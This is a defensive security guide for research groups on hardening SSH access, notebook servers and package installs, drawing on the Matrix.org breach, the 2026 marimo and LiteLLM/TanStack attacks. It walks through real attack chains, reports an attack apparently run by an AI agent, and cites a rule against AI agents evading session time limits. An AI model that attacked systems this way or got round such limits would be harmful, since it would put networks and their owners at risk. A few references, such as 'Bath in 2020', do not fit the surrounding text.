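Matrix.org, which runs the largest server on an open messaging network, lost control of much of its production network this way in 2019. On 13 March an attacker broke into an out-of-date build server and used it to reach a machine for testing apps. The attacker left a program there that waited for someone to sign in with a forwarded agent. An engineer did so on 4 April, and the program used the engineer's keys to add the attacker's public key to the root accounts of other machines. By the time the team noticed, on 10 April, the attacker's key was on 19 hosts.

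Several engineers had set their laptops to forward their SSH agent to every Matrix.org machine because they thought they could trust their own servers. Common advice at the time was to forward an agent only to trusted machines, but this offers little protection when an intruder has already been on one of them for three weeks without anyone knowing.

The attacker reached the production database and probably copied users' hashed passwords. The team rebuilt its servers and signed everyone out. Some of the affected machines had held the team's software signing keys, so it had to publish its Android app as a new product and lost the old app's ratings and download count. During the rebuild, the team replaced the wrong API key for the service that directs visitors to its website. The attacker used the compromised key, which still worked, to send visitors to a defaced page. The attacker at LiteLLM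 later also used a key that nobody had revoked.

### Copied, hijacked and added keys in ATT&CK

MITRE lists each of these methods as a separate technique, and defenders have to look for each in a different place. When an attacker copies a private key (T1552.004), an unfamiliar program reads the SSH folder on the laptop. Adding a public key (T1098.004) changes a file on the destination. Using someone else's agent is SSH Hijacking (T1563.001), part of Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from one machine to another. MITRE ATT&CK's *Remote Service Session Hijacking* (2020) suggests looking on the remote machine for a process that opens another user's agent socket.

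An attacker can also add an SSH key to a rented cloud machine without first signing in to it. MITRE explains that someone with the right cloud permissions can do this through the provider's command-line tool or API. If the key is added to an account with more privileges than the attacker already had, the attacker gains those privileges. A research group that rents GPUs should therefore limit who can change a machine's settings in the cloud console, as well as who can sign in over SSH.

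Malware that developers install by accident now routinely steals SSH keys. MITRE lists three programs from 2026 that do this: TeamPCP's credential stealer, Mini Shai-Hulud, and CanisterWorm, which researchers also link to TeamPCP. MITRE doesn't record which machines the attackers then accessed with the stolen keys. An older criminal group, Rocke, used SSH keys from infected machines to spread its cryptocurrency-mining program through a network, so this kind of malware can move between machines the same way the 2020 intruders did, but faster.

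### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Thief with a copied key file | Intruder on a remote machine | Unattended scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump host, no forwarding | Still gets in | Cannot reach the laptop's agent | Keep working |
| Forwarding restricted by destination | Still gets in | Can use the key only for permitted machines | Keep working if the route is on the list |
| Hardware-held key | Needs the device as well | Needs a forwarded agent and a touch | Stop at the first request for a touch |
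| Short-lived certificate | Gets in until it expires | Can use a forwarded agent until it expires | Stop when it expires |

A jump host is a machine between the internet and the cluster that relays SSH connections. People used to sign in to the jump host and start a second connection from there, which needed either a forwarded agent or a key stored on the jump host. OpenSSH's ProxyJump setting avoids both. The laptop connects to the jump host, then makes a separate encrypted connection through it to the login node. The laptop signs both logins itself, so an intruder on the jump host can interrupt the traffic to the login node but can't read it or request a signature. The intruder could still imitate the login node if the researcher accepted an unfamiliar host key, so the centre should publish the correct fingerprints.

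Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs, controls SSH access through jump hosts. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how these hosts run from read-only images and contain only the software they need. Someone outside the Isambard team can use a "kill switch" to disconnect and block one user, or shut down the whole service. Such a switch would have been useful to Bath in 2020. However, jump hosts control only SSH, and an editor's remote-development tunnel can bypass them.

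Turning off agent forwarding is the easiest change, and most researchers will lose nothing they use. Those who fetch private code on the cluster can keep a separate key there that can only read that repository. OpenSSH disables forwarding by default, but people often copy settings that turn it on. The sample configuration in NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* guide still enables it for the centre's own machines. NERSC's keys expire after a day, but a researcher's agent may also hold a permanent key for their code host, and forwarding exposes that key too.

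Users who need agent forwarding can restrict it. Since version 8.9, released in 2022, OpenSSH has let users list the machines a key may log in to and the routes by which a request may arrive. The agent checks each request against that list. Miller, an OpenSSH developer, warns in *SSH agent restriction* that the check on the destination is much more trustworthy than the check on the route. An intruder on a permitted machine can still use the key for every destination permitted through that machine. The feature also needs recent software on most of the machines involved and an accurate `known_hosts` file, so it suits a few administrators better than a whole research group. The restrictions exist only in the agent, so they don't stop a thief who copies the key file.

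A researcher can create her SSH key on the same kind of hardware security key that protects her browser sign-in. The key file on her laptop is then useless without the device, and each new connection needs a touch. But Miller points out that an attacker with access to her forwarded SSH agent can wait to send a request until she is about to connect. She expects a touch prompt then, and the prompt may not show which machine the signature is for.

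Touching the security key for every file copy soon becomes annoying. Connection sharing reduces the number of touches by sending later sessions through a connection that is already open. The configuration in *SSH connection sharing (Linux and macOS)*, a guide from the Swedish supercomputer centre NSC, keeps the shared connection open for two hours. During that time, malware on the laptop can open new sessions through it without a touch, so a shorter period is safer on a machine that runs a lot of untrusted code.

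### Certificates that last a day

With SSH certificates, the cluster no longer needs a list of each user's keys. The servers instead accept certificates signed with the centre's key. A researcher signs in through the centre's usual page and receives a certificate that ties her public key to her username and an expiry time. When she connects, the server checks the signature and expiry time, and her laptop proves that it holds the matching private key.

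NERSC's sshproxy tool issues a key and certificate that last 24 hours by default. Credentials on MLeRP, an Australian machine-learning platform, also last 24 hours, according to its *SSH Credentials* page. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs Isambard-AI, allows 12 hours, according to its *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* page. Users there run one command each day and approve the request in a browser.

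A certificate is only as safe as the sign-in used to obtain it. NERSC's standard sign-in uses a password and a six-digit code, and a relay site can capture both. Users can also sign in through their home institution, which is safer if that institution requires a security key. But NERSC notes that someone who has recently signed in this way may not have to do so again, so malware that controls a researcher's browser might be able to obtain a new certificate without the researcher's involvement.

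Some users automate the daily step. An unofficial client, sshproxy-rust, stores both the NERSC password and the secret that generates the one-time codes. A thief who gets both can request new certificates until the user changes those credentials, so the certificates' 24-hour limit gives very little protection. *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, a paper about NERSC's move to multi-factor sign-in, found the more difficult challenges "largely social rather than technical". A centre that wants to avoid such workarounds has to give users an approved way to run automated work.

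### Long jobs and unattended scripts

A researcher doesn't need a two-week certificate for a two-week training run. Once she submits the job, a scheduler such as Slurm runs it under her account whether or not she is connected. She needs a new certificate only to check on the job or collect the results.

Interactive sessions are harder to control because the server checks the certificate only when the connection begins, so a session can stay open after the certificate expires. Many researchers also use tmux, a program that keeps a command line running on the login node after they disconnect. BriCS ends a session after 24 hours without input, and its security policy forbids long-running tmux sessions on login nodes. Attempts to get around the time limit, "including by AI agents", break its terms of access. A researcher who lets a coding agent work overnight therefore has to run it as a job.

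Scripts that run outside the cluster, such as a nightly data upload, can't touch a security key or type a code. NERSC reviews individual requests for longer-lasting keys. In Canada, researchers can ask to use special nodes that don't require a second factor but are more limited in other ways, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Automation in the context of multifactor authentication*. They have to explain what they will automate and which commands it will run. The nodes ignore `authorized_keys` files and accept only keys that users have registered centrally. The document's example key works only from one range of network addresses and can run only an approved set of Slurm commands, so a thief who copied it would have to work from that range and still couldn't open a command line.

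### What remains of 1,800 permissions

Suppose an organisation has 150 researchers with three keys each, and four hosts accept every key. That makes 150 × 3 × 4 = 1,800 standing permissions. Each one lets whoever holds the private key sign in to one host at any time until someone removes the key from that host.

The organisation then replaces the keys with 12-hour certificates. If all 150 researchers request one each weekday morning, and each certificate works on four hosts, there are 600 permissions during the day and none late in the evening or at weekends. The weekly total falls by 88%, from 1,800 × 168 = 302,400 permission-hours to 600 × 12 × 5 = 36,000. Ten automated workflows, each with a restricted key for one host, would add ten standing permissions, or 1,680 permission-hours a week.

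These figures assume that the servers stop reading the old `authorized_keys` files. If they don't, all 1,800 permissions remain and the certificates add 600 more. Administrators can configure the servers to read keys only from a folder that ordinary users can't change, as Matrix.org did after its breach. This also prevents an intruder with a researcher's account from adding a key, unless the intruder has gained root access.

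A thief who copies a new key and certificate at 9:05 can still use them on all four hosts until the evening. The organisation also has to protect a new secret, its signing key, because anyone who stole it could issue a certificate in any researcher's name. That key should be kept in dedicated hardware, on a machine that does nothing else. When a researcher leaves, the administrator only has to disable her sign-in, and her last certificate expires within 12 hours. Under the old system, the administrator would have had to find and delete up to 12 lines.

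The change is safest in stages. For the first month, the servers can accept both certificates and old keys while administrators check the sign-in logs to see which old keys people still use. Administrators can first remove the keys with no recent sign-in. The owners of the remaining keys can then switch to certificates or apply for an automation key before the servers stop accepting the old ones.

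## Running notebook servers without exposing them

Researchers who connect to a GPU cluster over SSH often want to work there in a notebook, a document that combines text, code and the code's output. Notebooks open in an ordinary browser, so one wrong setting can let strangers run code on the cluster from their own browsers.

### Browser, server, kernel and terminal

Four programs take part when a researcher works in a notebook:

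1. The browser displays the notebook and sends the researcher's code to the notebook server.
2. The server checks her credentials, reads and saves files, and passes the code to a kernel.
3. The kernel, a separate process, runs the code and returns the results.
4. The terminal, which the server can also start, gives her a command line in the browser, much like an SSH session.

The kernel and terminal run under the account that started the server, so anyone who gets past the server's login can read the researcher's SSH keys and submit jobs in her name. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, calls a notebook "a backdoor into the user's account". Disabling the terminal does little to limit this access, because code in a kernel can also start a shell.

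*Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (Milligan, 2018) explains that Jupyter relies by default on local-only connections and the token in the web address. On a login node, accepting only local connections doesn't keep out other users, because they are on the same machine.

The token is easy to give away. Jupyter prints it when the server starts, so if the server runs as a cluster job, the token may end up in an output file that colleagues can read. A researcher may also send a colleague the full address, which includes the token, to show him a plot. According to Jupyter's documentation, every signed-in user can do everything by default, so the colleague can also run code under the researcher's account.

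### How a server ends up on the network

The local-only default suits a researcher whose browser and GPU are on the same machine. When the GPU is on a cluster, the safe method is an SSH tunnel, which carries the browser's traffic to the server inside an SSH connection. Milligan points out that such workarounds can be too complex for users who aren't sophisticated and motivated.

It is quicker to tell the server to listen on 0.0.0.0, which means every network address the machine has. Some researchers also set an empty token and password to avoid the long web address, which Jupyter advises against unless something else controls access. Docker can also expose a server running in a container, because it normally publishes the container's port on all of the host's addresses unless the user specifies one.

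*Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), a study of bugs in notebook software, notes that the software was originally designed for one person on one machine. Organisations now run it on company networks and shared platforms, where a missing access check matters far more.

### The marimo attacks of 2026

Marimo is a newer Python notebook with about 20,000 stars on GitHub. On 8 April 2026 its developers disclosed that its server's terminal didn't check who was connecting, though other parts of the server did. Anyone who could reach the terminal's address could open a command line with a single connection. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-407* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, this worked even when the owner had switched authentication on.

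Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that attackers first exploited the flaw on the cloud security company's honeypots, decoy servers left open to attack, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Nobody had published attack code, but the advisory named the unprotected address.

The attacker ran a short script at 07:31 UTC to confirm that the flaw could be exploited, then returned to look around by hand. In a third session, at 07:43, the attacker opened the `.env` file, which held fake cloud keys, searched for SSH keys and left. Sysdig's figure of under three minutes for the theft covers only that session. The attacker had the cloud keys about 13 minutes after first contact.

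During the first 12 hours, 126 addresses contacted the decoys, but only one exploited the flaw. The other 125 scanned ports or sent web requests, which happens to many machines on the internet. Sysdig suggests that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into working attacks. That is plausible, but this attack was simple enough to build without AI, and Sysdig judged that the attacker explored the system by hand.

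More attackers soon followed. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, counts 662 exploit events at Sysdig's decoys between 11 and 14 April, from 11 or 12 addresses (the article gives both numbers). One attacker, who accounted for 195 of these events, failed to open a connection back to their own machine, then took a database password from the notebook's environment and logged in to a decoy database. Another installed a backdoor from a Hugging Face page whose name resembled VS Code. Its installer supported Linux and macOS and set the backdoor to restart after a reboot.

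On 10 May an attacker got much further, according to Clark (2026) in *AI agent at the wheel*, taking two cloud credentials from a marimo server and using one to read an SSH key from Amazon's secrets store. The attacker used the SSH key to enter a gateway machine and copied an internal database from there in under two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, though the article's timestamps span about 69 minutes. He concludes that an AI agent was composing the commands, partly because they included guesses at table names and a planning note in Chinese. Clark does not say whether the machines were decoys, but the same sequence would work on any network where a notebook's cloud key can read other systems' secrets.

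### What honeypots can and cannot show

A honeypot gives good evidence of what an attacker does after getting in. If the attacker later uses a planted credential, that also shows the theft had a purpose. A honeypot gives only an upper limit on how long after an advisory the first attack came. Sysdig, for example, set up its marimo decoys only after the advisory appeared, and someone may have attacked a real server earlier.

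Honeypots can't show how many real servers attackers entered, because nobody knows how closely the decoys resemble them. An attacker who recognises a decoy may leave without doing anything interesting. A honeypot's design also limits what researchers can observe. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study using decoy AI model servers, reported no attacker moving to another machine, but its decoys didn't allow for it. Sysdig saw such movement partly because it had provided a database to move to.

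### Open Jupyter servers

Attackers were using open Jupyter servers long before the marimo flaw, usually without exploiting any software flaw. In the Qubitstrike campaign of 2023, an attacker opened the terminal on a Jupyter honeypot and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers* reports that the attacker's script also added an SSH key for later access and stole cloud credentials. Researchers had planted one of those credentials, and Darktrace reports that someone then tried to use it.

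Mining continued in 2025. *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) describes a campaign that infected Windows and Linux machines through misconfigured servers. That July, SecurityWeek reported on Koske, malware that reached misconfigured JupyterLab servers and chose a miner to suit the machine's processor or GPU. A researcher may notice a miner because it slows down her jobs. The first marimo attacker installed nothing and would have been much harder to spot from the machine's performance.

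There is no good public figure for how many Jupyter servers are open today. An internet scan by Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Its summary gives no separate number for Jupyter, and an exposed server may still require a login. Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint* lists 50 JupyterLab servers in the United States as 68.49% of its observations, which implies a world total of only 73, surely a small fraction of the real number. An organisation will learn more by scanning its own addresses.

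### Opening someone else's notebook

An attacker can also send the researcher a notebook and wait for her to open it. Jupyter is designed so that opening a notebook doesn't run code. The server keeps signatures of notebooks whose code the user has run. If a notebook has no matching signature, Jupyter removes dangerous content from its saved outputs before displaying them. But once she runs a cell, its code can do anything her account can.

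Two flaws in 2026 weakened that protection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42557* (2026) describes a JupyterLab flaw that let an attacker put a deceptive button in a saved output. Clicking it could run code without the researcher choosing to run a cell. Corgea's *Jupyter Notebook Vulnerable to Authentication Token Theft via CommandLinker XSS* describes a related flaw that let a malicious notebook steal the researcher's login token after one click. The developers fixed both in JupyterLab 4.5.7 and Notebook 7.5.6.

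Other programs that open notebooks have had similar problems. In *More than just data*, Nizry found that a link inside a mathematical formula could leak the token from JupyterLab Desktop. Researchers should replace this application because its developers no longer issue security fixes. Nizry recommends treating an untrusted notebook like an untrusted program. A researcher can do this by reading the code in a plain text editor, then opening the notebook in a disposable virtual machine, as she would for a coding test.

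### Keeping hub users apart

With a notebook hub, researchers don't have to start servers themselves. In JupyterHub, the browser connects to a proxy, which sends new users to a login page. Once a user logs in, the hub starts a notebook server for them and the proxy routes their traffic to it. At the Minnesota Supercomputing Institute, where Milligan worked, the hub starts each server as an ordinary cluster job.

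A shared notebook hub has to stop an intruder who has one student's password from reaching everyone else's work. The operating system provides most of that separation, so each server needs to run under its own user's account or in its own container, without access to other people's files. If several users' servers run under the same operating-system account, giving each user a separate hub login protects very little.

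Users' servers also need to be separated in the browser, which treats pages from the same domain as parts of one website. A malicious page on one user's server may therefore be able to act on the server of another user who opens it. By default, JupyterHub doesn't let users share their servers. It can also give each user a separate subdomain, which administrators should turn on before they allow sharing between people who don't trust one another.

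Shared settings folders are easy to miss. OSV's *CVE-2026-73417* (2026) describes a flaw through which an attacker could plant a settings file that JupyterLab applied automatically, running the attacker's code with the victim's access. Versions 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 fix it, but even with the fix, ordinary users shouldn't be able to change a shared settings folder. An administrator can check all this with two test accounts. The first account should not be able to read the second user's files, open the second user's server or write to the shared folder.

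### Closing an exposed server

The steps below apply both to hubs and to servers that researchers start themselves. If a server was already open to the internet, its owner should first disconnect it and then replace every credential it could read, since attackers may have copied them without leaving evidence.

1. **Find the servers.** The command `jupyter server list` shows a user's own running Jupyter servers, but not marimo or other people's servers. The defender also needs to list the programs listening on each machine, scan the organisation's addresses from outside and review the firewall rules of rented cloud machines. A single scan misses servers that run only during the day. Repeating it at different times, and comparing the results with the cloud bill, will show machines that nobody listed.

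2. **Bind them locally.** The server should listen only on 127.0.0.1, the machine's address for itself, and researchers should reach it through an SSH tunnel. A launch script or a container's port setting can undo this without warning. The mistake shows as 0.0.0.0 in the list of listening programs, or as a login page that opens from another machine without the tunnel. Local binding also doesn't stop every web page. In July 2026 Pluto Security reported that a malicious website could reach a local connector between Jupyter and AI assistants by changing the address behind its own domain name to 127.0.0.1. The connector's developers fixed this by checking where requests came from.

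3. **Put authentication in front.** If several people need a server, a separate proxy should require the company sign-in, with a security key, before passing on any traffic. This would have blocked outsiders from the marimo terminal even though marimo's own check was missing. The usual mistake is to leave the original port open, so that an attacker can go around the proxy. To test for it, the defender opens the server's direct address in a private browser window. A notebook or a Jupyter login page means that the proxy isn't protecting it.

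4. **Remove broad cloud rights.** The notebook should have its own cloud identity, which can read the data for its project and write results to one place. In the May attack, a key without access to the secrets store would have stopped the attacker before the SSH key. Deleting key files is not enough. Like the October LiteLLM malware, a program that *InferD* (2026) records on a decoy AI server sought the credentials that the cloud provider issues to the machine itself. If the limits are too tight, researchers will paste in personal keys, which will show up in the next secret scan and in the cloud log.

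5. **Patch within hours.** The marimo advisory appeared at 22:50 London time, and the first attack on Sysdig's decoys came at 08:31 the next morning. A team that read its security mail at nine would have been too late. It needs someone on call, or a rule that automatically cuts off outside access when a serious advisory appears.

Defenders who waited for official lists would have learned of the flaw much later. It had no standard identification number when the attacks began, so scanners that search by number could not have found it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 23 April and gave federal agencies until 7 May to fix it, according to The Hacker News. Defenders should subscribe to the advisories of each notebook project their researchers use.

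Checking version numbers can miss a vulnerable server. Sysdig listed marimo 0.20.4 and earlier as vulnerable, but marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* extends the range to 0.22.5 and 0.23.0 contains the fix. A researcher may also upgrade one Python environment while her server runs from another, or put off restarting the server because a restart would stop her experiment. In either case, the server still runs the old version although the package manager reports the new one. The defender should check the version of the running server and, if it is vulnerable, block access until the researcher can restart it on a fixed version.

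## Installing packages and model files safely

Upgrading a vulnerable notebook server closes one way into a researcher's account, but the upgrade also runs code that someone uploaded to a public index, perhaps only minutes earlier. One install command can bring in dozens of other packages that the researcher didn't name.

### When a package's code runs

PyPI distributes Python packages in two forms. The researcher's machine has to build a source distribution, and the build can run any code the publisher included. A wheel is already built, so the installer, pip, only unpacks it and runs none of its code during installation. A researcher can set pip to accept only wheels, which blocks attacks during the build. However, some GPU libraries have to be compiled against the machine's own versions of PyTorch and Nvidia's software, so this setting would stop them from installing. It is safer to compile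 them once in a container without credentials and share the resulting wheel within the group.

Code in a wheel usually runs when a program imports the package. If the wheel contains a startup hook, code can also run whenever Python starts. The two malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 involved both methods. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, version 1.82.7 started its credential stealer when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8, released 13 minutes later, added a startup hook. Pip is a Python program, and many editors start Python in the background to check code, so a researcher could set off the hook without using LiteLLM.

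Many researchers also install packages from npm, the main JavaScript package index, because it distributes several coding agents. Until July 2026, npm automatically ran any install script in a package or its dependencies. Version 12 skips these scripts unless the project has approved them (Trent, 2026, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*). The change doesn't stop malicious code that runs only when a program loads the package.

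### Look-alike packages and poisoned releases

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new project, often with a name one typo away from a popular project's. According to PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM, people create 700 to 800 projects every day, too many for the staff to inspect by hand. A researcher can avoid most look-alikes by copying the install command from the library's website. Names suggested by a chatbot need more care, because language models sometimes invent package names and an attacker can register them.

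A poisoned release is a malicious new version of a package that people already trust. The name is correct and the upload comes from the real project's account, so checking the spelling doesn't help. Attackers usually need a publishing credential to release one, and they often get it from an earlier victim. The malware copies tokens from everyone who installs the package. Some of those people maintain packages of their own, and the attackers use their tokens to publish the next poisoned release.

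Attackers compromised LiteLLM through such a chain. On 19 March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP poisoned Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run in their build jobs. Five days later the group used LiteLLM's own PyPI credentials to publish the two poisoned releases. It also poisoned telnyx, a package for a communications service.

Snyk says that LiteLLM's build job downloaded the poisoned Trivy, which then stole the publishing token. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* casts doubt on this, because its researchers found the clean version of Trivy in the build logs of every run they sampled. They still think Trivy was probably the source, perhaps through a developer's machine, but nobody has confirmed the exact path. The build job could read more than 230 secrets, including keys for cloud providers and for every model provider LiteLLM supports, although a job that only scans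 code for flaws needs almost none of them.

LiteLLM was an attractive target because many organisations use it as a gateway and give it all their model keys. On a Kubernetes cluster, the malware in the compromised releases also tried to read every project's secrets and install a backdoor on each machine. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the releases may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations.

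### How many installs took the newest version

PyPI's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that nearly half of LiteLLM installs took the newest version because users hadn't pinned one. Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes, or about 780 times a minute. That is 46% of the package's normal rate, which PyPI puts at 15 to 20 million installs a week, or an average of about 1,700 a minute.

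The true share could be lower. The 1,700 is an average that includes nights and weekends, while the attack came on a Tuesday during European working hours, when installs are probably more frequent. Snyk gives a higher normal rate of 3.4 million downloads a day, which would reduce the share to about a third. Security scanners and mirrors also download every new release, and many other downloads come from automated build jobs, so the figures don't show how many researchers installed the malware. They do show that a poisoned release of a popular package can spread widely within minutes.

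Some of the people affected had not chosen to install LiteLLM. Callum McMahon, who gave one of the first warnings, was testing a plugin for the Cursor editor that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. People who ran LiteLLM's proxy from its official Docker image were safe because the image's build pinned the version of each package.

### TanStack and the two OpenAI devices

TanStack is a family of open-source tools for building web applications. It had already adopted the practice that experts recommend after a token theft, so its release job published to npm with a short-lived credential instead of a stored one. On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP got around this. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, describes three steps:

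1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a copy of the repository. An automated job ran the proposed code with the main repository's rights, although nobody had approved it.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that other jobs reuse.
3. TanStack's real release job later loaded the altered files. They read the job's short-lived credential from memory and used it to publish.

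Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to TanStack's own review, which is summarised in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware, Mini Shai-Hulud, then spread using its victims' credentials. VentureBeat cites a count of 403 malicious versions across 172 packages within 48 hours. According to SC Media, these included packages from Guardrails AI and the language-model developer Mistral AI, so the attack reached machine-learning researchers as well as web developers.

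Two OpenAI employees' devices installed one of the packages. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers entered a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open and took some credentials from them. The repositories also contained OpenAI's signing certificates, which operating systems use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. An attacker with a stolen certificate could try to pass off malware as a genuine ChatGPT app.

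OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the employees' sessions, changed all credentials in the affected repositories and replaced the certificates. It gave Mac users until 12 June, about a month, to install newly signed versions of its apps. The company found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no sign that the attackers had reached customer data. This is OpenAI's own account, though an outside firm took part in the investigation.

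Attackers poisoned the JavaScript package Axios on 31 March, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the incident affected a certificate for signing OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI then began to configure employees' machines to refuse very new packages, introducing the settings in phases. Six weeks later these two devices still didn't have the settings, which would have stopped them from downloading the malicious package.

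An organisation introducing such a setting in stages should start with the people whose repositories contain signing keys or release credentials. The setting takes only a line or two in a configuration file, so there is little reason to delay it for everyone else. Signing certificates are also safer in dedicated hardware than in a repository, where anyone who can read the code can copy them.

Other companies lost data in the same attack. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an intrusion that stayed within the company's GitHub environment.

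Responders needed to isolate the infected machine first, then immediately revoke the stolen tokens from another one. VentureBeat cites a finding by Wiz that the malware could delete the user's home directory if someone revoked the tokens while the malware was still running.

### What a three-day cooldown would have blocked

A cooldown blocks package versions published less than a set time ago. The installer takes the newest version that is old enough, and by the time a malicious release reaches that age, the index has usually removed it. The table compares a 72-hour cooldown with the time that four poisoned releases spent on PyPI in 2026.

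| Poisoned package | Time on PyPI | Share of a 72-hour cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | 3.5% |
| telnyx, March | 3 hours 42 minutes | 5.1% |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 43 minutes | 2.4% |
| Microsoft's agent-framework, November | 55 minutes | 1.3% |

A three-day cooldown would have blocked all four, and so would a one-day cooldown. The extra two days are for attacks that take longer to find, such as those that start on a Friday evening. The rule covers only what the package installer downloads, so it would not have stopped anyone from pulling the infected container images of the October attack.

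PyPI's staff recommend setting the cooldown for the whole machine, which both pip and uv (a faster installer that many researchers use) support. The cooldown then applies to every install made with those tools, including those a coding agent starts. A researcher may have four or five package managers, though, and each needs its own setting. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists many package managers that added cooldowns in 2026, including npm and Mamba, which installs scientific software.

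A cooldown can also fail without warning. Nesbitt cites an old version of pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, that didn't recognise the cooldown setting and ignored it. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found a repository whose four-day cooldown had no effect because its owner had written `default` instead of `default-days`. The defender should test each tool by trying to install a harmless package version published that morning. If the tool installs it, the cooldown isn't working.

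Cooldowns inconvenience people. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) reports that one company's week-long cooldown blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. All the blocked packages that Jurković checked were normal releases. Researchers will notice the delay most when a new model comes out, because running it may require a library version released the same day. They need a quick way to make an exception for that library, preferably in a container without credentials, or they will turn the cooldown off.

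Tanaka and colleagues provide some evidence that people can tolerate the delay. They studied 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that used Dependabot, a tool that proposes package updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them had set a cooldown, most often of seven days, and none had dropped it entirely. But these projects chose the rule themselves, and many adopted it only in the last two months of the study, so a research group that has the rule imposed on it may be less patient. In July, GitHub gave Dependabot a three-day cooldown by default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026), but this doesn't affect packages that researchers install by hand.

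### Security fixes and the problem of who goes first

A cooldown delays security fixes as well as bad releases. Attackers exploited the marimo flaw within ten hours of its publication, so a researcher who waited three days to install the fixed version would have left her server open to attack for most of that time. Dependabot therefore doesn't delay security updates. With pip or uv, the researcher has to override the cooldown herself, so she needs to know about the flaw. A group that adopts cooldowns therefore also needs a vulnerability scanner or someone who reads the advisories.

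The exception should cover one version of one package and require a published advisory. Release notes are not enough, because an attacker can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix.

Cooldowns also depend on someone else finding the malware first. Security companies scan new uploads whether or not anyone installs them, and PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically after reports from researchers it trusts. One objection is that if everybody waited three days, attackers would only have to wait three days too. That would be a serious problem if only victims found malware, but a universal cooldown would give scanners more time before the first victim.

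The March LiteLLM attack is less reassuring. McMahon noticed it because the startup hook had a bug. The malware started new Python processes, each of which set off the hook again, until his machine ran out of memory. Without that bug, the first report might have come much later. The attackers also tried to hide the warning by closing the public report with a maintainer's stolen account and burying it under meaningless comments. Boost Security counted 293 of these among the report's 334 comments, posted from accounts that mostly belonged to real developers. PyPI still received 13 reports through its own form, and the attackers could not close those.

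A patient attacker can also outlast a cooldown. In 2024, someone who had spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux, added a backdoor that went unnoticed for about five weeks, so a seven-day cooldown would not have helped. Cooldowns work well against credential thieves who use stolen tokens, because the real maintainer may notice an unexpected release within hours. These thieves caused most of the package attacks on researchers in 2026.

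### Lock files

A lock file lists the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, with a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When the researcher rebuilds the environment, the installer uses only those versions and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. Rebuilding a project from a lock file made before 24 March would not have installed the malicious LiteLLM versions. Lock files also make results easier to reproduce.

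Snyk warns that hash checking would have accepted the malicious files, because the attackers uploaded them with valid credentials and the hashes were correct. Anyone who created or updated a lock file during the attack could have locked in a malicious version, so the researcher should create her lock file with the cooldown switched on.

`pip freeze` records only package names and versions, not file hashes, so its output isn't a lock file. If pip has no hashes to check, an attacker with a publishing token could add a new file to an old, trusted version, and pip might install it. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). No confirmed attack on PyPI had used this method before the change. Hashes also protect newer releases, which the 14-day rule doesn't cover.

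Lock files suit projects that last for months, but they do less for a researcher who creates a new environment every afternoon to try an idea, because she has nothing to lock yet. The cooldown protects her until she does.

### What attestations prove

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which repository, automated job and build service produced a package file. A user, or a company's package source, can reject any version that didn't come from the expected job.

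This check can stop an attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads directly. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports no matching release in Microsoft's repository. The attacker had also uploaded only a wheel, although Microsoft always publishes a source distribution with it. Both signs suggest an upload from outside the normal process, which attestations are designed to reveal. But users can require an attestation only if the project normally provides one. LiteLLM began using Trusted Publishing, which makes attestations possible, only after the March attack.

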